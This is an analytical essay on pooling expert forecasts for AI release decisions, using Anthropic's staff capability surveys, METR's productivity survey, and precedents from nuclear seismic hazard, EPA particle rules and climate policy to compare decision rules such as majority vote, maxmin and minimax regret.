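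The officer's overall judgement is harder to assess. Like a pooled forecast, it combines the experience of many employees, but outsiders cannot see how much weight each person's experience received or tell whether a different officer would have decided otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for the judgement is hard to make clear.

### The determination under each answer

The published counts show what Anthropic would have concluded if it had relied on each respondent's answer alone. For both models, the table uses the older threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher. It counts a 50% chance as a yes and assumes that the one person who thought Mythos Preview could already do the job was not among the four who gave it a 50% chance.

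| Whose answer decides | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each respondent in turn | 5 crossed, 11 not crossed | 15 not crossed, 1 unknown | 5 crossed, 13 not crossed |
| The majority | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| The most worried respondent | Already crossed | Depends on the missing answer | Already crossed |

The majority result is the same in every column, so the follow-up and the missing answer would not matter to a company that decided by majority vote, but they matter a great deal to one that would act on a single serious warning. Whether a company should act on a single warning is a separate question about how to make decisions when forecasts are not combined.

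The choice of respondent would probably have made little difference to what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The model already had the security that the policy required above the threshold. Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to the standard of the affirmative case, so that it wouldn't have to depend on subjective assessments like this one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, within days of the launch. The report was a hedge, like the safeguards in the running example. Writing it took some effort, but it met much of the extra requirement that would apply if the five respondents were right rather than the eleven.

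The later risk report had no such hedge. It claimed that the risk was very low, and that claim depended much more on the survey.

### What a coarse scale loses

Sixteen answers of "below 50%" can't show that a probability is very low. Suppose the developer in the running example, which switches to safeguards at 5% and to holding back at 40%, had received Anthropic's survey results. (Anthropic's own switching probabilities are unknown.)

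If each "unlikely" means a probability from 0% to 50%, and each of the five other answers means one from 50% to 100%, the linear pool of the first answers lies between 16% and 66%. The developer can't tell whether to add safeguards or hold the model back, but it knows that it shouldn't release the model as it is. If all five people change their answers to "unlikely" in the follow-up, the pool lies between 0% and 50%. Any of the three options could then be the best, so the developer can no longer rule out releasing the model as it is.

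A finer scale with an option for probabilities below 1% would have helped. If all sixteen people had chosen that option, the pooled probability would also be below 1%, and the developer could release the model. It could still release the model if one person had instead put the probability between 1% and 50%, because the pooled probability could then be no higher than 4.1%. But if one person had given no answer, the pooled probability could be as high as 7.2%, and the missing answer could change the decision.

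An answer box generally hides no important differences unless a switching probability falls inside it. The developer's first switching probability, 5%, and its second both fall well inside "below 50%". A colleague at 1% would want to release the model and one at 45% would want to hold it back, but the survey would record them as agreeing.

### Clarifying an answer or changing it

A developer has good reasons to go back to staff whose answers look wrong. The threshold was easy to misunderstand, because Anthropic stresses that it means much more than doing most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks. Someone who says the model can already replace a colleague but can't manage a week's work with help has probably misread one of the questions, and counting that answer wouldn't preserve a real disagreement. Anthropic also published the original split, without which outsiders couldn't have questioned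 the summary.

The weakness is that people can misread a question in either direction. Some of those who answered "unlikely" may have had a harder threshold in mind, such as replacing an experienced researcher, or may have forgotten the three months of improvements. Anthropic did not report contacting any of them.

Suppose, for example, that 5 of 20 employees believe a model can do the job and 15 don't, and that one in five of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is 7 yeses, 3 of them mistaken. If the company questions only those seven employees, it corrects the 3 mistakes and reports 4. If it questions everyone, it also finds the employee who wrongly said no, and reports the true figure of 5.

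The one-sided follow-up is therefore more accurate than the first answers, because when most people believe "no", most of the mistaken answers will be "yes". But the remaining error makes the model look less capable, and it grows if the conversations also change people's minds. If 2 of the 4 people who meant "yes" back down when their employer asks them about it, the company reports 2 yeses instead of 4.

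Anthropic gave two explanations for the revised answers. One was that respondents had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold," and correcting that misunderstanding makes the answers comparable. The other was that respondents became more doubtful "upon reflection," which means they had understood the question but changed their minds. Reconsidering may have improved their answers, as it often does, but the eleven were not similarly invited to reconsider, and some of them might have become less sure that the model fell short. In the Delphi surveys of AI risk discussed earlier, every participant could revise their answers.

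This also affects how to read Anthropic's remark about Mythos Preview, because the number of worrying answers would probably have gone down if Anthropic had held a clarifying conversation only with the people who gave them.

I think Anthropic was right to ask follow-up questions, but it shouldn't have replaced the original count with the revised one in its summary. It could have reported both and said how many people had misread the question and how many had changed their minds. With only sixteen respondents, it could also have put the same follow-up questions to everyone, including those who answered "unlikely".

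Some independent evidence supports the suspicion that enthusiastic reports turn out to be overstated when checked. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias, a concern that also applies to its earlier follow-up.

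### How reliable staff reports are

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about what they gained from AI tools. It asked three differently worded questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value they would have produced without AI. When it asked about speed, the median answer was 3 times. METR had expected a gap between speed and value, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much. But two of the value questions that should have produced nearly equivalent answers did not.

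METR had little to check these answers against. In an earlier experiment, it had compared 16 software developers' estimates with measured results, and the developers had overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In the new survey, METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It did not examine low answers in the same way, so this check was also one-sided, but METR did not change any of the respondents' answers.

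If staff tend to overrate how much AI helps them, their judgement that a model can't replace a researcher is more reassuring. This known error would make a model look more capable, while the survey's framing and one-sided follow-up would both make it look less capable. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The experiment also tested only estimates of how much a tool had already helped, which is very different from estimating what a new model could do with three more months of development.

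People who used AI more reported larger gains, while METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the earlier experiment and adjusted for it, but they may have adjusted too much or do different work. The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR advises AI companies to define the central question more carefully, survey enough people, and ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be better placed than individual staff to judge how much value AI adds across a team. It would also like companies to run METR's survey internally so that their answers can be compared with everyone else's.

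Anthropic's experience also suggests that the choice of respondents matters. Its earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. They reported smaller productivity gains, with a median of 100% and a range of 30% to 700%. Anthropic noted that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who seldom use a model can't know much about what it can do.

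## Whether experts should be combined, and what regulators have done

Climate scientists and nuclear engineers argued about whether to combine experts' estimates long before AI companies surveyed their staff. Opponents mostly object that the pooled number doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Supporters mostly reply that someone has to make a decision and can't base it on five different probabilities at once.

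### Keith's case against combining

*When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) set out the best-known version of the objection to doing so. David Keith worked on climate and energy policy, where experts disagreed about nearly every important quantity.

He starts from the point that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. An equal-weight pool treats the two as equal. If the developer had also invited seven colleagues who share E's view, the mean would be 40.5% instead of 13.2%, and the developer would hold the model back even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

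Keith's premise is correct, but it only rules out reading the share of experts who hold a view directly as the probability that the view is true. If experts are right more often than not and reach their views separately, the number who hold a view is still some evidence for it.

He also distinguishes disagreements about parameters from disagreements about models. Engineers who use the same formula but disagree about one coefficient can reasonably average their values, but scientists who disagree about how the system works cannot average their theories, because there may be no theory in between that either would recognise. For example, if one expert thinks a dangerous capability appears whenever an AI model is large enough and another thinks it requires a new training method, there is no intermediate theory to adopt.

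A person can still give each theory a 50% chance, and a linear pool does the same. Unlike averaging dates, this keeps both possibilities open. So probabilities can be averaged across models despite the distinction between models and parameters. But that distinction makes the weights harder to defend, since Keith has argued that they can't come from counting experts.

According to Keith, combining experts is "difficult" when plausible methods lead to different conclusions. If they all lead to the same conclusion, an analyst can use any of them. Otherwise, analysts usually look for a better method, but Keith thinks they should treat the difficulty as a "warning flag" and look for another kind of analysis. The developer's case is difficult in this sense, because using the mean supports safeguards, while using the median or the geometric pool supports releasing the model as is.

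Comparing the pools takes little work, and a developer can do it without accepting the rest of Keith's argument. But the comparison can miss a real disagreement. Suppose four experts say 1% and a fifth says 20%. The mean is 4.8%, the geometric pool 1.9% and the median 1%. All three are below the developer's 5% switching probability, yet the fifth expert would add safeguards.

Keith's last premise is that most audiences don't need a single number. Analysts who insist on one are preparing tools for an imaginary "benevolent world dictator" who will weigh all the costs and benefits of climate change and set policy for everyone. Governments, companies and voters have different stakes and powers, and Keith argues that narrower analyses would give them more robust results with less need to pool opinions.

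For AI, this holds for some decisions but not others. A published risk report has many readers, including regulators, customers and insurers, and each has a different loss table. A pooled 13.2% would leave out information that most of them need. But at a developer, someone has to make a single decision about release.

### Morgan's advice on diverse opinion

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who ran several climate studies with Keith, gave similar advice from long experience of interviewing experts. His 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, reserves elicitation for cases where the best available research leaves too much uncertainty for a timely decision. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk partly based on that paper, Morgan said that it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgements than to combine them.

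That advice fits how Morgan chose experts. He wanted someone from every major school of thought, rather than the representative sample a pollster would want. On a panel chosen that way, the number of people who hold a view reflects whom the organisers invited, so an average that weights the panellists equally does not measure scientific opinion.

Morgan led a less strict guide for the US government, the Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009). It says that the method of combining experts' distributions makes little difference if they overlap substantially. If they barely overlap, the guide says it is often best to run the whole analysis separately for each school of thought, because an outlier may be right and everyone else wrong. The separate runs show decision-makers whether the disagreement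 affects the decision. The guide notes that apparently deep disagreements sometimes make little difference to policy.

Morgan's studies also show how much a consensus statement can leave out. In 2005 he and his colleagues asked 24 leading scientists how strongly small particles in the air affect the Earth's energy balance. They compared each scientist's 90% range with the range the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published at about the same time. Even when they added the two components of the IPCC's range together in the way that made it widest, 13 of the 24 scientists had a lower limit below it, and 7 had an upper limit above it.

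Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, advised the IPCC to question its authors individually before they began to work on a consensus. An AI company could do the same with very little effort by recording each staff member's probability before they meet to discuss the model.

One of Morgan's rules needs a qualification. He says that analysts should "definitely not" combine experts' distributions when the result will go into a non-linear model. Suppose one expert expects 2 degrees of warming, another expects 6, and damage rises with the cube of the warming. The damage is 8 units under one forecast and 216 under the other, an average of 112. Averaging the forecasts first gives 4 degrees and damage of 64, which is far too low. But a linear pool that keeps a 50% chance of each forecast still gives 112. The rule holds for averaged estimates and for pooling several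 linked inputs one at a time. With one uncertain input, a linear pool gives the correct average damage, although that average hides the gap between 8 and 216.

Morgan also doubts that predictive expertise exists for every subject. He thinks it becomes less likely as questions move away from natural science and well-tested models towards the behaviour of people and societies. The harm from an AI model depends on what criminals attempt, how companies respond and how quickly governments act. If nobody can predict those things, keeping the forecasts separate makes that ignorance easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

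### Treating experts as evidence

The main reply to Keith comes from Bayesian decision theory, which requires a decision-maker to have one consistent set of probabilities. Suppose a developer relies on E when buying protection and on D when selling it. At E's 60%, the developer would pay 50 for a contract that pays 100 if the capability is present. At D's 3%, it would sell an identical contract for 5. If it makes both trades, the payouts cancel and it loses 45 whether or not the model has the capability.

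Those probabilities need not be an average of the experts' answers. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, proposed that the decision-maker treat each expert's answer as a piece of evidence, much like a reading from an instrument. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, reviewed the methods that grew out of this idea. For a yes-or-no event, the rule is

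odds after hearing the experts = odds before × (probability of these answers if the event is true / probability of these answers if it is false).

Suppose the developer gave the capability a 10% chance before asking anyone, so the odds were 1 to 9. From experience, it thinks a low answer from A, B, C or D is twice as likely when a capability is absent as when it is present. It thinks E is four times as likely to say 60% when the capability is present as when it is absent. These figures, like the forecasts, are invented. The developer's updated estimate depends on how the answers are related.

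| What the developer believes about the answers | Odds multiplied by | Probability | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are separate evidence | (1/2)⁴ × 4 = 1/4 | 2.7% | Release as is |
| A to D relied on one test, so they count once | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 18.2% | Release with safeguards |
| All five are separate, but E says 60% about every model | (1/2)⁴ × 1 = 1/16 | 0.7% | Release as is |
| A to D count once, and E says 60% about every model | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 5.3% | Release with safeguards |

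This method incorporates Keith's point about head counts. Four low answers count for a lot if they came from four separate investigations, but for little more than one answer if they all came from the same test. A developer should also want to know how often E is alarmed, because a 60% from someone who says 60% about every model is no evidence.

The probabilities that go into the rule are hard to find. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, experts usually know much of the same research but judge it differently, and it is hard to measure how far the shared research makes their answers dependent. Its guide reports that simple weighted averages have usually done as well as more sophisticated methods. In the table, moving from four separate answers to one shared answer changes the decision, and the developer may have only a rough idea which is closer to the truth.

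The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Bayesian argument applies to the person making the decision, while Keith and Morgan are mainly advising the analyst who prepares the evidence. An analyst can hand over five separate results, and the developer can form one probability from them. The Bayesian method needs the separate answers, since nobody can tell from a pooled 13.2% who said what or why.

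### Weighting experts by their performance

If experts can't be weighted by head count, they might be weighted by past accuracy. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer both the questions that the decision depends on and test questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts give three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

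The outer values form a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about once. The probability of missing three or more times through bad luck is 7%. For four or more misses it is about 1%, and for five or more about 0.2%. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is a probability of this kind. (The full calculation also checks how the true values fall on either side of the middle estimate.)

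Experts could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method also measures how informative their answers are. An estimate that 5% to 10% of a population is exposed to a hazard, for example, is much more useful than an estimate of 3% to 90%. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

An expert's weight depends mostly on accuracy. Information scores, which are higher for narrower ranges, usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert has an accuracy score of 0.5 and an information score of 1, and another has an accuracy score of 0.005 and an information score of 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5 and 0.015, so the first expert gets 97% of the weight despite giving wider ranges.

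Weights like these could determine whether the developer releases the model. If only E fell below the cutoff and A to D had similar scores, the pooled forecast would be about 1.5% and the developer would release the model as is. If only E passed, the pooled forecast would be 60% and the developer would hold the model back.

Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in an earlier paper, *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), which covers 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 when both were judged on the questions used to set the weights, but this overstates its advantage because the weights were fitted to those questions. A fairer test used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the two methods, and repeated this for every such split.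 Performance weighting then had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies.

The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted pools were less statistically accurate than the equal-weight pools but about twice as informative. A developer worried about rare disasters might not want that trade-off, since a range that is too narrow can exclude the disaster.

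### Test questions for harms without precedent

Weights based on test questions are useful only if people who do well on the test also do well on the real question. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a long-running dispute about whether they do. Bolger and Rowe argued that test questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about a subject but is careful with ranges can outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to capture calibration, and that there is no reason to think it won't carry over to the real question.

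Both sides were thinking of earthquakes, chemicals and engineering failures, for which test questions can be close to the real ones. For AI, the available questions are mostly about benchmark scores, investment and model release dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about hard programming problems, on which an AI system soon beat the median forecast, would make a good test item. But a test made of such questions would favour people who expect rapid progress, and would show much less about who can predict whether criminals will use a model or whether its safeguards will hold.

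Questions about whether earlier models had dangerous capabilities would be closer to the developer's problem. Suppose E would have given each of five earlier models a 60% chance of having the capability, and none had it. That would happen only 1% of the time if E's forecasts were right, so five questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on E's method.

The same test is nearly useless for finding out whether a low forecast is too low. A forecaster who always says 0.1% would have given a run of 30 models without the capability a 97% probability, and one who always says 3% would have given it 40%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 30, but the probabilities they give this run differ by a factor of only 2.4. This weakness wouldn't matter for the running decision, where A and D both favour plain release, but it would matter a lot if an unprotected release could cost ten times as much.

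E may be worried about the new model because it differs from the earlier ones. If so, E would have given the earlier models low probabilities too, and those forecasts would not distinguish E from anyone else. Rae and Alexander conclude that expertise is weakest where there is little relevant past data and nobody understands the causes well. Both conditions often hold for new AI capabilities, so a good score on test questions should count for less in forecasts about them than in engineering.

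### When adding experts makes an average worse

Cooke's more recent work concerns a different way of combining experts, averaging their best guesses. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known. The errors were very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than a bell curve would predict.

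Averaging normally helps because individual errors cancel. With fat tails this can fail, because an occasional new error outweighs all the previous ones. Suppose nine experts expect an AI accident to cost $1 billion and a tenth expects $1 trillion. The mean is about $101 billion. If an eleventh then says $10 trillion, the mean rises to about $1 trillion. In the extreme case of a Cauchy distribution, the average of a thousand guesses is as widely scattered as a single guess.

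Cooke found that adding experts, or making a panel more diverse, made averages of point forecasts worse. When experts gave probability distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels had better statistical accuracy, and weighting experts by performance improved the results further. Cooke recommends combining distributions, never point estimates.

Cooke's warning doesn't support Keith, since Cooke recommends combining experts' judgments. It also doesn't apply directly to the mean of probabilities such as 0.1% and 60%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so adding one member to a panel of a hundred can move the mean by at most about one percentage point. The warning is most relevant to AI forecasts of money, deaths and dates, which have no such ceiling. A developer that asks staff only for a best guess of the damage from a misused model collects the kind of number that Cooke says nobody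 should average.

### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

These disagreements first became a problem for a regulator in nuclear safety. Colson and Cooke recount that a 1975 study of reactor risks for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found large differences between experts. The sharpest dispute came in the following decade, over earthquakes in the eastern United States.

Strong earthquakes are too rare there for past records to show how often one will shake a particular site hard enough to damage a reactor. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to make estimates from expert judgement, and a group of electric utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do the same. The experts estimated where earthquakes might start, how often they would occur, and how strong the shaking would be at a given distance.

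Livermore asked five specialists about the strength of the shaking. The fifth chose a model that gave much higher values than the others, and dominated the study's mean. Because the probabilities of such hazards are tiny, one much higher estimate can account for most of the mean. If four experts put the annual chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert. In the AI example, E similarly accounts for 91% of the mean.

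According to the NRC, the two studies' mean results differed significantly, and so did the views of individual experts within each study. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had its own nuclear sites to protect, then had to decide how to treat expert 5. For the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position*, part of a 1992 standard, gave Livermore's mean hazard both with and without that expert.

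Whether to include expert 5 affected what engineers would have to build. One draft of the standard left the expert out, and a later draft put the expert back in. A reviewer whose comments DOE printed with the standard objected that this raised the peak acceleration used in the evaluation by about 25% to 40%, and called the results with expert 5 outliers. Peak acceleration measures how violently the ground may shake, so a higher figure means stronger and more expensive buildings.

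DOE's advisers looked for numbers that would depend less on one person. According to the *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991*, Livermore's mean curve might not be realistic, and the median curves appeared to be the most stable. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (Cornell 1991) compared the two studies at about 70 sites and proposed a simple procedure that used the most dependable results from both. For sites that only one study covered, DOE recommended adjusting the median by a factor of 1.2.

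The median's stability is an advantage only if the outlier is wrong. If the developer uses the median, it in effect ignores E, and nobody has to defend that decision openly. NRC guidance for new plants used the median hazard in 1997 and switched to the mean in 2007.

Meanwhile Livermore went back to its experts. Some revised their judgements about how often earthquakes occur, the laboratory used a narrower range of ground motions, and the mean hazard fell substantially. The NRC, DOE and EPRI also sponsored a committee to recommend how future studies should use experts. Its 1997 report, *Recommendations for PSHA* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues), set out a procedure that engineers call SSHAC, after the committee's initials. According to a review by the National Academies, the committee concluded that the earlier studies, though done by competent specialists, had disagreed mainly because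 they had obtained their inputs from experts in different ways.

SSHAC's remedy was to combine experts more carefully. It defined four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. At the highest level, supporters of rival models present and defend them before a panel. Each panellist is supposed to evaluate all the models rather than argue for their own theory, and to advise on how to represent the views of the scientific community as a whole. A facilitator interviews the panellists separately and together, produces the final distribution, and takes responsibility for it.

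Livermore's specialists had each said which ground-motion model they believed, but a SSHAC panellist who believes one model must also say how much support the others deserve. If A to E were asked to do this, A to D might give some weight to E's theory and E some weight to theirs, even if none of them changed their mind. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk suggests that argument alone would move their personal forecasts very little, but it didn't ask participants to represent the whole range of informed opinion.

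Calculating the result with and without one expert therefore changed a figure that engineers would use, but the regulators' lasting response was a better way of combining experts' judgments. An AI developer could copy the comparison in minutes. The full procedure is harder to copy because it takes weeks or more of each expert's time, and the gap between models can be short. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Seismologists can also check rival models against small earthquakes and recorded ground motions. A panel would have much less evidence to evaluate for a capability that no AI model has shown before.

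### Twelve experts on fine particles

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept its experts' estimates separate when it tightened the limit on fine airborne particles in 2006. Long-term exposure to these particles raises death rates. Avoided deaths make up most of the benefit that EPA calculates for air pollution rules, so a rule's estimated value depends heavily on how many deaths a given reduction in pollution prevents.

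The agency commissioned interviews with twelve leading health scientists. Each gave a probability distribution for how much adult mortality would fall if average exposure fell by one microgram per cubic metre. Ten of the twelve thought it at least 90% likely that the particles cause the deaths associated with them. The other two said 70% and 35%.

EPA's analysis of the new standard then calculated the benefits twelve times, once from each expert's distribution. Everything else stayed the same, including the expected fall in pollution and the value placed on each avoided death. This applied the forecaster-by-forecaster procedure from the running example to a real regulation. The agency kept the results separate so that readers could see the full diversity of opinion on the panel.

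The average benefits in 2020 ranged from about $9 billion under the lowest expert's estimate to about $76 billion under the highest. The estimated cost was about $5.4 billion, which was less than the benefits under every expert's estimate, including that of the expert who doubted that the particles cause the deaths. The experts' disagreement therefore did not affect whether the standard passed a cost-benefit test. If the standard had cost $20 billion, it would have passed under the highest estimate and failed under the lowest.

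The twelve results could not have changed the standard, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. The agency prepared the analysis to inform the public and meet other requirements. In 2006 EPA lowered the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre, but the main controversy was over its decision to leave the annual limit at 15, which its scientific advisers had also recommended lowering. A federal court sent the annual limit back to the agency in 2009.

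AI developers could easily adopt the format of the particle study, which kept one consequential input separate, held the rest of the calculation fixed, and put every result next to the cost. But the reassuring result may not carry over to AI. EPA's experts had studies that followed hundreds of thousands of people for years, and their estimates of the benefits differed by a factor of about eight. In the adversarial collaboration, the final forecasts differed by a factor of about 170. With a gap that wide, many more switching probabilities fall between the forecasts.

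### Climate damage and carbon taxes

Climate economists have come closest to choosing a policy separately under each expert's view. In *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change*, Nordhaus (1994) asked 19 economists and scientists how much various amounts of warming would damage the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. An average across the panel would depend mostly on how many people Nordhaus invited from each discipline.

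Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, examined what these opinions implied for policy. They used DICE, Nordhaus's economic model for finding the carbon tax that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. With Nordhaus's own damage estimate, the best initial tax was about $5 per ton of carbon. Most of the alternative estimates they tried, taken from other published work and from the survey, led to a significantly different policy. When they ran the model on distributions of damage estimates, most of the resulting taxes were much higher than the original and a few were lower. They recommended reporting a distribution of best taxes instead of a single figure.

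Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, kept differing opinions separate for another quantity, climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They put conflicting published distributions, drawn from research teams' studies rather than interviews with individual experts, into the climate-economy model DICE. They then valued emission cuts using a rule that gives extra weight to the distributions under which a policy does badly. The cuts were worth more when the decision-maker was more averse to ambiguity, and in some plausible cases they were worth much more.

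Separating the opinions clearly changed the policy recommended in these models. An effect on actual policy is much harder to find, and neither paper describes a government choosing a tax this way. Later official advice favoured combining them. Colson and Cooke note that a 2017 report by the US National Academies recommended the classical model for expert judgements used to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton.

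A tax or a budget can take any value, so almost any disagreement among experts will change the best one at least slightly. A developer choosing between release and delay can usefully check whether the disagreement changes the best option. A government choosing how much to spend on AI safety instead needs to know how much it would lose by adopting one expert's budget if another expert were right.

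Both climate papers also ran every opinion through a single economic model, DICE. If DICE misrepresents how economies respond to warming, all of the separate results share the error. Keith's warning about end-to-end analysis therefore applies here, even though neither paper averaged the experts' opinions. A developer that runs five forecasts through one loss table runs the same risk. If the true loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is ten times the figure in the table, the developer will still see four experts in favour of plain release, although B, C and D would all want safeguards if they knew the true loss.

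## Rules for choosing when the distributions stay separate

A developer that has worked out the best option under each forecast still has to choose among those options. In the running example, four forecasts favour releasing the model as is and one favours holding it back. Economists and philosophers have proposed many rules for such cases. They mostly meant them for one person who can't settle on a single probability and keeps a set of them, but the rules work the same way for a set of five people's forecasts.

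Some rules compare options by their expected loss under each forecast. Others compare them by regret, which is an option's expected loss minus that of the best option under the same forecast.

| Forecaster | Regret from release as is | Regret from safeguards | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | 0 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| B (1%) | 0 | 3.2 | 11 |
| C (2%) | 0 | 2.4 | 10 |
| D (3%) | 0 | 1.6 | 9 |
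| E (60%) | 48 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest | 48 | 4 | 11.9 |

### Counting forecasters

Majority rule gives each forecaster one vote for the option that is best under their distribution. Four of the five forecasters vote to release the model as is, so that option wins. If no option gets more than half the votes, the developer can have the forecasters vote on the options two at a time. For a yes-or-no event and an odd number of forecasters, the option that is best at the median forecast then wins, because in each vote everyone on the same side of the switching probability chooses the same option.

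With more than two outcomes, the majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one forecaster expects losses of 0, 1 and 2 from options a, b and c, a second expects 2, 0 and 1, and a third expects 1, 2 and 0. Two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

A vote count also leaves out how much is at stake. Under the forecasts of A to D, the loss from a plain release is between 1.6 and 3.9 lower than the loss with safeguards, but under E's forecast it is 44 higher. Voting does discourage exaggeration, which matters in a company where staff know what their answers will be used for. If E badly wants to stop the release, reporting 99% instead of 60% raises the mean by almost eight points, but E still has only one vote. Even so, the count doesn't reflect the size of the loss that E forecasts.

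People who see several forecasts side by side similarly tend to follow the majority. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, gave participants an imaginary Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the switching probability was 20%. When the temperature forecasts were spread evenly, participants gave more weight to the worst one than to the best. When most forecasts were clustered near one end, they relied mainly on the cluster, although they were somewhat cautious on average. A manager who looks at a chart of the developer's five forecasts may therefore discount E without deciding to.

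Unanimity is a stricter rule, under which the developer prefers one option to another only if all five forecasters do. E disagrees with the others on every pair, so the rule doesn't select an option. The developer could keep its existing plan unless everyone prefers a change, but then it would release the model or hold it back according to what it had already planned, and the argument would move to which plan should be the default. Unanimity is more useful for ruling out options than for choosing among those that remain.

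### Worst cases and regrets

A cautious developer can find each option's highest expected loss across the forecasts and choose the option with the lowest one. The highest expected losses are 60 for a plain release, 16 for one with safeguards and 12 for holding the model back, so the developer holds it back. Economists, who count gains instead of losses, call this rule maxmin expected utility.

In this loss table, no option's expected loss falls as the dangerous capability becomes more likely, so the rule amounts to acting on the highest forecast alone. The rule can also accept a much larger expected loss under most forecasts to avoid a slightly larger one under the highest. Suppose improved safeguards led to a loss of 0.1 if the capability is absent and 20.1 if it is present. Their expected loss would be between 0.1 and 0.7 under the forecasts of A to D, and 12.1 under E's. The developer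 would still hold the model back at a loss of 12, to save 0.1 if E is right.

Supporters of the worst-case rule can soften it by giving the worst case only part of the weight. The optimism-pessimism rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected losses, and a more pessimistic developer gives the worst case more weight. If the worst case gets less than about 8% of the weight, the developer releases the model as is. Between 8% and 67%, it adds safeguards, and above that it holds the model back. Another version averages the worst case with the linear pool's expected loss. Under that version, the developer adds safeguards until the worst case gets about 57% of the weight. The developer still has to defend the weight it chose under either version.

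A developer that minimises its largest regret would add safeguards, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 11.9 for holding back and 48 for a plain release. Whichever of the five forecasts it should have followed, its expected loss would be at most 4 above the lowest it could have achieved. The same rule can be used to set a budget or a date. In Bostrom's launch model, for example, it would give a wait slightly shorter than the three years implied by the linear pool.

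The trouble with regret is that it depends on which options are on the table. Suppose the developer could also move the model into a closed security programme. This leads to a loss of 14 if the capability is absent, but a gain of 10 if it is present, because the programme learns how to defend against it. The largest regrets become:

- release as is: 60.4
- release with safeguards: 16.4
- hold back: 12.4
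- closed programme: 13.9

The developer now holds the model back instead of adding safeguards, although it doesn't use the closed programme and has learned nothing about the model. The programme does very well under E's forecast, so adding safeguards now has much higher regret there. A defender of the rule can say that regret measures missed opportunities, and the programme is a new opportunity. That is fair if the option is real. But anyone who wants a particular result could get it by proposing options that nobody intends to take, so the developer should settle its list of options before it calculates any regrets.

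### Which options survive

A developer can also use the forecasts to eliminate options before choosing. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules for making decisions with a set of probabilities, including the worst-case rule. All three reject an option as inadmissible if one other option has a lower expected loss under every probability in the set.

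Maximality is the most permissive of these rules. It keeps any option that no single rival beats under every forecast. All three of the developer's options remain, because a plain release has the lowest expected loss under four forecasts, holding back has the lowest under E's, and neither beats safeguards under all five.

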